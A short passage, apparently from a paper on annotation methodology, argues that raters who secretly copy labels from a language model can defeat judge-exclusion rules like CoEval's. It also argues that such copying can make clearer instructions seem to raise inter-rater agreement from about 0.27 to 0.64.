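Secret use of a model also gets around rules about which models may judge others. *CoEval* (2026) drops any judge made by the same company as the model it is testing, so that no model scores its own family. A requester can't apply this rule to a rater who appears not to be using a model.

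Finally, the requester may credit new instructions for a rise in agreement that came from raters copying a language model. In one task from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for difficult cases, and agreement among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. In the earlier copying model, the same rise would occur even if the instructions were no better, provided raters began copying about 71% of their answers from a language model as accurate as they are. If the requester then gave those instructions to people who worked alone, agreement would fall back to about 0.27.
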